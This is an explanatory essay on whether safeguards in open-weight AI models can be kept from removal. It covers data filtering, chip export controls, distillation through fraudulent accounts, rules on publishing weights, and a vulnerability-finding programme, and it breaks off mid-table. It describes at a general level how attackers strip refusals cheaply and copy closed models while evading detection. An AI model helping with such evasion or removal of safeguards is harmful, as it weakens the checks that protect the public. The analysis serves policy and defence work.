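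In 2025, O'Brien didn't think this mattered much, because anyone with the right documents could read them without a model. He has since changed his mind. By autumn 2026 he had AI agents running his experiments around the clock, and they helped him a great deal even though he already knew how to code. An agent that carries out a project can likewise help someone who could, in principle, do all the reading alone.

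O'Brien now worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies will treat it as a complete solution. Some of the publicity was too optimistic. His co-author Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. But its scores rose in the attacks, so it had acquired some of the missing knowledge.

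The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), ranks filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model. But it warns against relying on prevention alone once the weights are public.

### Locked and encrypted weights

Developers could also let people run a model without giving them weights they can freely alter. Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. With homomorphic encryption, the developer would publish an encrypted model, but only the developer could prepare inputs for it. Another option is to publish most of a model and keep the rest on the developer's servers.

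Nobody has shown that hardware locking, encryption or model splitting works at frontier scale. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment that many users don't have. Existing encryption systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is tens of thousands of times larger. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A model under any of these restrictions would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since users could not run all of it independently.

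### Whom does a defence stop?

Whether an attacker can undo a defence depends partly on how the cost compares with the attacker's budget. The figures in this example are invented. A company publishes a large model that lacks some dangerous skill or refuses to use it. Training a comparable model with the skill from scratch would cost $300 million. A hobbyist can spend $1,000, a criminal group $100,000 and a state $1 billion.

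| Defence | Cost of undoing it (invented) | Hobbyist | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | $200 | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Unlearning | $5,000 | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Filtering | $400,000 | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Ideal defence | $300 million | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |

Filtering falls far short of the ideal in this example, because undoing it costs 1/750 as much as training a new model. It still stops the hobbyist and the criminals. The ideal defence would also stop attackers with budgets between $400,000 and $300 million, such as a small state with skilled hackers but no leading AI company. It would not stop the rich state, which could pay for a new model, though that state would gain nothing by starting from the published one.

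The table assumes that each attacker works alone, but as Tse and colleagues note, one person's modified copy can reach many users. If a richer criminal group restored the missing skill and put its copy online, the hobbyist would only have to download it. Filtering therefore protects against poorer attackers only until somebody who can afford to undo it shares the result. An intelligence agency would probably keep its copy secret, but an activist might release one.

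A model's size also provides some protection. ITHome reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, too much for practically any single consumer machine. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can pay for the hardware and expertise to run and retrain them. This weakens the case for relying on tamper resistance against such actors, since they can also best afford to undo it.

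### Which abilities can developers withhold?

Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data can durably limit a model's knowledge of a technical field with its own literature, as it did with dangerous biology. They find that it works less well on very specialised scientific topics and on simple tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

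A capable model might also infer what its developers left out of its training data. One commenter on O'Brien's account of his research suggested that a model that understood physics and chemistry well could work out how a bomb works without having read about one. Preventing that might require removing so much science, or so much reasoning ability, that the model would no longer be useful. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice.

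Hacking is a harder case than biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to find it and understand how it could be triggered, which is also much of an attacker's work. Developers are reluctant to remove this ability from their models. Bengio and colleagues use it as their example of a conflict between safety and usefulness, because customers highly value strong coding skills.

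Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but was weak at building attacks, which is some evidence that general ability can be separated from attack-building skill. Refusals don't seem to explain this weakness, since TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work in government tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers, as an American official has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained few examples of hacking.

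Moonshot then deliberately removed hacking-related texts and exercises from the later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept those for general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, though it still beat its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the figures.

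On other measures, the filtered model is still very capable at hacking. It scored 74.7 per cent on the browser-engine test, compared with 54.4 for GLM-5.3, according to Moonshot's results as reproduced by ITHome. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also very good at programming, scoring 65.7 per cent on a test of coding in a terminal, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. These comparisons are with rival models, so they don't show whether the filtering slightly weakened its programming.

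Moonshot's experience is only a partial test of pretraining filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably retains whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their biological data from the beginning. Earlier filtering might reduce hacking ability further, but it might also do more harm to ordinary programming. O'Brien thinks cleanly separating the two is "plausibly difficult", though he remembers thinking the same about biology.

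Other Chinese companies are now restricting their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing hacking material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, "but it's not perfect".

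These efforts are worth less if a rival releases a model with the skill they withhold. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test, higher than the filtered Kimi. An attacker has no reason to spend money restoring Kimi's missing skill if they can download a better hacking model. Tamper resistance in one model therefore protects defenders only up to the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative.

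### Actors who choose their own training data

No method of this kind constrains an actor who trains a model from scratch. A state with its own developers can pretrain a model on everything that O'Brien and colleagues discarded, and on classified research that no public model was trained on.

A state may not need to do the training itself. Moonshot has already trained a less restricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5 per cent, to measure the effect of its filtering. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has asked for that version. But Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets, and a government with that view would have an obvious interest in the stronger version.

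Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data would hinder a thief who stole that model, but it would do nothing if the developer also kept a fully capable version for vetted customers, because the thief would steal that version instead.

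## Can governments and companies prevent or restrict such models?

A safeguard in one model does not stop an actor from training another model without it. To stop that actor, governments and companies have to restrict access to what it needs, such as chips, the weights of a finished model, or enough of that model's answers to copy it. The American government tightened several of these restrictions in late 2026. They appear to be slowing Chinese developers, but China still has capable models.

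### Chips and smuggling

Chips are an obvious target for restrictions because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. American export controls require companies to get a licence before selling advanced AI chips to China. The controls apply to the seller, usually Nvidia, and to its customers in other countries.

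How much the controls restrict depends on the government in power. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers, including 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. Suppliers had delivered none of the approved chips by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

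The known smuggling cases are much smaller. Gomes describes how the Justice Department dismantled a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of the number approved for legal sale but enough to train a capable model. Nobody knows how many chips undetected networks smuggle.

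Enforcement has also been uneven. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to them.

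By then a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had strengthened support in Congress for tougher rules. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling China chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200. Eastland gives the length of the ban as at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban.
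- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some other way of checking where they are.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chip-making tools from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

None of the three was law in early December 2026, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act may be weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the government rely on "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training and looked only at that version, but both provisions are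 in the bill's text.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a new American rule against this practice, which took effect on 19 November.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

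A cluster just below the limit could still perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in three months at 40 per cent of its top speed. That is roughly a quarter of the amount at which European law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, but not to removing an existing model's refusals.

The rule also covers some attempts to evade it. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between sites. The rule requires a licence for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the American government sees a higher risk of diversion. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)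 notes that if a data centre won't give a supplier information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use.

When the rule was a week old, the Business Times published a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the restrictions could push the launch of Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. That loss is not certain. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

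Analysts interviewed by VOA expected the rule to affect companies differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its own processors. He doubts that China's chip industry can yet supply enough computing power for training, and he calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether its chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the performance gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could make China's industry less vulnerable to such controls over time.

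Companies can also adapt by using fewer chips. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. Even if that is overstated, limits on computing power give every affected company a strong reason to look for such savings.

### Guarding the weights

Chip controls do little good if a rival can steal a trained model. Preventing theft is mostly the developer's job, and the RAND study on securing weights gives developers a five-level scale for measuring their security. The first two levels are meant to stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals, the third criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, the fourth routine operations by leading cyber powers, and the fifth those powers' highest-priority operations. A company that is well protected against criminals can therefore still be vulnerable to a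 determined intelligence agency.

The law does not require every developer to meet these levels. Stronger security costs money and slows research, because researchers can't reach the weights as easily. A company competing to release the next model first may therefore decide not to protect its weights against theft by a state, even though a theft would harm many people outside the company.

Even perfect security leaves other ways to get an unguarded model. A developer may publish its model's weights, or a government may ask a company in its own country for a less restricted version, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A rival can also extract much of the information in a closed model by querying it.

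### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Many companies do this legitimately, with their own models or with the owner's permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how Chinese developers allegedly do it without permission.

The stronger model can write training examples, show its reasoning steps for the weaker model to imitate, remove errors from existing data, and grade the weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially valuable for difficult tasks, such as translating a large program into another programming language, where it takes a very capable judge to tell whether the answer is correct.

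Anthropic says that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's R1 needed only about 6.4 billion tokens for its supervised fine-tuning, according to Epoch AI. A third of the extracted total would be about 8 to 21 times as much, which is a very large supply of high-quality training data, though CNAS overstates the difference as "orders of magnitude".

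The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee make the same accusation in their November report, saying that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The committees also blame legal trade, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports their concern about American data-labelling companies that sell training data to Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3 and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

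American companies try to detect suspicious customers and close their accounts. Many also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic added a feature that prevents users from editing conversation history, because editing it can help them extract reasoning. Those trying to get around these measures also adapt. CNAS describes a single proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

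Privacy promises make detection harder. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon receives their requests and guarantees not to share them with the model's developer. A Chinese company that spreads its requests across several services may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. Stopping one company may also achieve little if its rivals can distil from a Chinese model that already has the stolen ability.

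The defences may nevertheless be working to some extent. One of Reuters' sources said GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, though The Business Times could not get a comment from Zhipu. Chan thinks these safeguards mainly affect post-training and so slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. The two restrictions may therefore work better together than separately. CNAS admits that nobody can measure precisely how much distillation has helped. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

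Guardrails on one company's model can also affect models that others distill from it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memorandum that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately remove security measures from the resulting models, ASIS International reports. But a copy can learn only from the answers the original model gives, so refusals by a commercial model can reduce what an unguarded copy learns, even if the copy itself never refuses. This may help explain Kimi K3's weakness at building attacks.

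So far the American government has done more to condemn distillation than to punish it. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions in July, but officials have not yet acted against Chinese AI companies. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those who distil American models without permission.

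### Rules on publishing weights

A government can quickly cut off access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including those the order did not cover (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar order would not remove GLM-5.3 from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

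Rules on open weights therefore have to apply before release. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt the developer from these duties, which took effect in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor an open model afterwards.

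The Act binds companies that supply models in the EU but does much less to restrict people who modify those models. Gomes points out that, under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, whereas removing refusals takes negligible computing. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. Banning open weights would not have prevented that, though a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect what its customers upload.

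Licences are an even weaker barrier. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. They also found no common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish, so one company may freely release a model that another considers unsafe.

The United States has focused on who buys Chinese models. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The House committees want to extend the ban to federal contractors and to all models developed in China, and to remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists other recommendations, including a record of the AI components in a product. The administration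 has also discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models.

These measures might make American companies less dependent on China, but they would do little about misuse, because most people who strip a model's safeguards don't sell to the federal government and so aren't bound by its procurement rules. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the same House report. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could take down modified models, but the developer of Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals, is working to keep it available if that happens, according to the NPR story that WXXI News carried.

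Beijing may end up restricting Chinese open models more effectively than Washington can, because it has authority over the developers. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to its companies' most advanced models. A ban would prevent new downloads by criminals and smaller states, but China's own military would still have access to the models.

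### The case for open weights

Restricting open-weight models would also hurt the businesses that use them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and companies also value the freedom to adapt a model to their own data. Uren finds the House report "a bit handwavy" about the specific dangers of using Chinese models, and prefers its proposal to fund competitive American ones. That would help American businesses, but it would also give attackers another source of capable open models unless they had stronger safeguards.

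Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders examine it. Because CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, it did not have to rely on Zhipu's claims about the model's abilities. Researchers who study how to make safeguards last also need weights they can attack. A ban on publication would leave more of this work to the companies that sell the models and the testers they invite.

For much of the world, open models are also the main alternative to renting AI from abroad. Gomes cites a count in which 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. Gomes argues that if rich countries restrict open weights without offering an alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, informal copies and suppliers with little oversight, so governments will see less of how AI is used and gain little safety. The evidence for this is uneven. Chip smuggling clearly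 grew under export controls. But a survey that Gomes cites, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had found staff using forbidden chatbots, is weak evidence of whether would-be attackers become more dangerous.

The deepest objection to restricting these models is that it would concentrate power. The developer of Heretic argues that allowing only the powerful to have unrestricted models "will lock in power structure forever". Part of this objection holds even if open models are dangerous. To keep an ability out of private hands, a government would have to know who owns powerful computers and what they run on them. It would also keep the ability for itself, as governments usually do with weapons. Anyone who fears what a government might do with an unguarded model has reason to worry about making the government its only lawful owner.

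Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer has to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it, and riskier models get more limited forms of release. This fits the fact that a developer can publish weights after a delay but can't recall them once they are out. Waiting loses little for a model with few dangerous abilities that tests can quickly clear. It loses more for a capable general-purpose model, and the disagreement is about models of this kind.

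### Why restrictions weaken with time

Every restriction on training has to contend with falling costs. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today. If efficiency improves by the same factor *g* each year, the cost after *t* years is $1 billion divided by *g*ᵗ:

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
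| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |

The slower, threefold rate is realistic. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or improved a little less than threefold each year. Cheaper chips would make the cost of training fall faster. A criminal group with $100,000 could afford the training after a little more than eight years at the threefold rate, or about five years at the sixfold rate.

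The same arithmetic applies to chip controls. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 20,000 H100 chips today would need about 740 in three years, just below the limit in the new American rule. The government could lower the limit, but it would then have to inspect many more data centres, including many owned by universities and ordinary businesses. At that rate of improvement, a control that triples a rival's costs delays that rival by about one year.

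Leaders benefit from the same improvements. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an "access effect", where more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", where each actor gets more performance from the same budget. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years a follower can match today's $1 billion frontier model for $37 million, but a company that still spends $1 billion gets what would have cost $27 billion at the start. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and they can warn others about the dangerous ones and use their stronger models to prepare.

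This answers part of the worry, because having a better model than the attacker helps a defender a great deal. But some dangers depend on a model's absolute ability. If a model can guide someone through making a pandemic virus, a more capable model elsewhere does not make those instructions less useful. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments must prepare for a world in which dangerous abilities are widely available.

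An actor can also avoid most of the training cost by distilling or downloading an existing model. They then pay mainly to run it, and running costs have fallen even faster. Gomes cites a 280-fold drop in the price of running a GPT-3.5-level model between November 2022 and October 2024.

### A government that builds its own

Most of these measures are ways for a government to restrict somebody else. Domestic law does little to restrain a government that wants an unguarded model itself. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. American export controls limit Nvidia's sales to China but not to the Pentagon. Courts can sometimes protect a company that refuses to cooperate, but they can't make the government's other suppliers refuse too.

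The remaining option is restraint by other states. A treaty would need a way to verify compliance, and chips are again the most promising thing to check. Gomes proposes building "attestation" into them, so that a chip produces evidence of what it is running or cannot run large jobs without approval. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. Gomes recognises that older chips without the mechanism are already widespread, and that monitoring computers on this scale threatens civil liberties. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the mechanism out.

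The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, while the nuclear powers keep theirs. A similar agency for AI might prevent many smaller states from acquiring powerful offensive models but leave those of the United States and China in place.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence, want to go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and halt research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how they are used, so members would not have to trust each other. The researchers believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but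 admit that the political will does not exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make the plan less effective, which is again the problem of falling costs.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. This deterrence requires no signed agreement, as long as rivals believe the threat is real.

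The threat of sabotage can deter only projects that rivals can detect. Rivals may find a huge training project, but adapting an existing model for hacking is much easier to hide, and few governments would bomb a data centre to stop it. The threat also depends partly on the ability to break into well-defended networks, so every state that relies on it has a reason to build better offensive models of its own.

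The two leading governments have agreed to far more modest measures. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit between their presidents, the United States and China would hold regular talks on advanced AI. The American announcement also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could help prevent a war if one country's model attacked the other's hospitals by mistake, but it does not limit what either country may build.

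Verification is better suited to limiting how powerful future models become than to preventing unguarded ones. If inspectors could reliably count chips, a treaty might keep anyone from training a model far more powerful than today's. But inspectors couldn't tell from a chip count whether a model refuses orders, and they couldn't recall weights that developers have already published.

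## Can defenders stay ahead of unguarded models?

Controls on chips, weights and publication mostly delay unguarded models rather than prevent them. How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. One strategy is to give defenders the strongest models first, so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons. But she thinks trying to keep such abilities from bad actors forever, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would be futile and oppressive. Because the cost of any given ability keeps falling, she compares AI to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch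 a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She proposes treating the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Temporary restrictions lengthen this period by postponing its end, as do better forecasts by letting preparations start earlier. The preparations need not involve AI. For example, governments could teach infrastructure companies what to expect or plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack.

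Toner does not promise that this will work. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse. She is less confident that adaptation would help against loss of control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

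*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It notes that controlling which systems exist and who has them gets harder as developers multiply, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, goes further with "defensive acceleration", the idea that society should deliberately speed up technologies that protect people relative to those that help attackers. His proposal would give defenders better tools to use in the time Toner's buffer provides.

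### The limited release of Mythos Preview

The largest trial of this strategy began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose programming skill also made it very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

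Anthropic did not release the model to the public because the company had no safeguards strong enough to block dangerous requests. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including several in power, water and health care. That brought the total to about 200, but *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. In October, Anthropic merged the project into a broader scheme with three levels of access, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The highest level has the fewest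 restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the American government vet the organisations at this level together.

Independent tests support Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous. AISI judged it a step up from earlier frontier models, especially in multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

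By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's post as quoted by Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were a new trend or a single jump.

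### From finding flaws to fixing them

In May, Anthropic published a progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. But the maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

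Anthropic gave three reasons. First, maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Second, some fixes had probably gone unnoticed. Third, there were too few people to do the work. Each serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Five months later, there was still a large backlog. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives these totals for open-source software, covering findings by all Claude models up to 2 November 2026:

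| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report, so the backlog begins before maintainers hear about them.

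Companies can move faster because they control their own code. In three weeks, customers of a commercial Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws. But Firefox and this tool may be unusually good cases. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 organisations and Anthropic itself had found more than 135,000 flaws, with just over 9,300 patches released so far. That is about 7 per cent if each patch fixes one flaw, though some may fix several. These counts are second-hand.

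*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and compares them with all 37,966 findings. This comparison is unfair to the maintainers because nobody had told them about most of those findings. But progress has been slow. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while total findings grew by nearly 12,000.

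VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number is hard to interpret, because flaws often enter the catalogue around the time they are fixed, and a successful programme would also leave attackers few flaws to exploit.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for anyone to check. He may be right about finding flaws, and that would not contradict AISI, which used its networks to test whether a model could carry out an attack. Anthropic says many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If so, defenders had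 less of a head start in finding flaws than in anticipating automated attacks.

### What a few months can buy

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still open is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). The table compares a fast and a slow rate of repair after four and seven months. The rates are invented, but the times are the two lags that AISI found between closed and open-weight models in hacking.

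| Attackers' lag | Still open if defenders fix half every 3 months | Still open if defenders fix half every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
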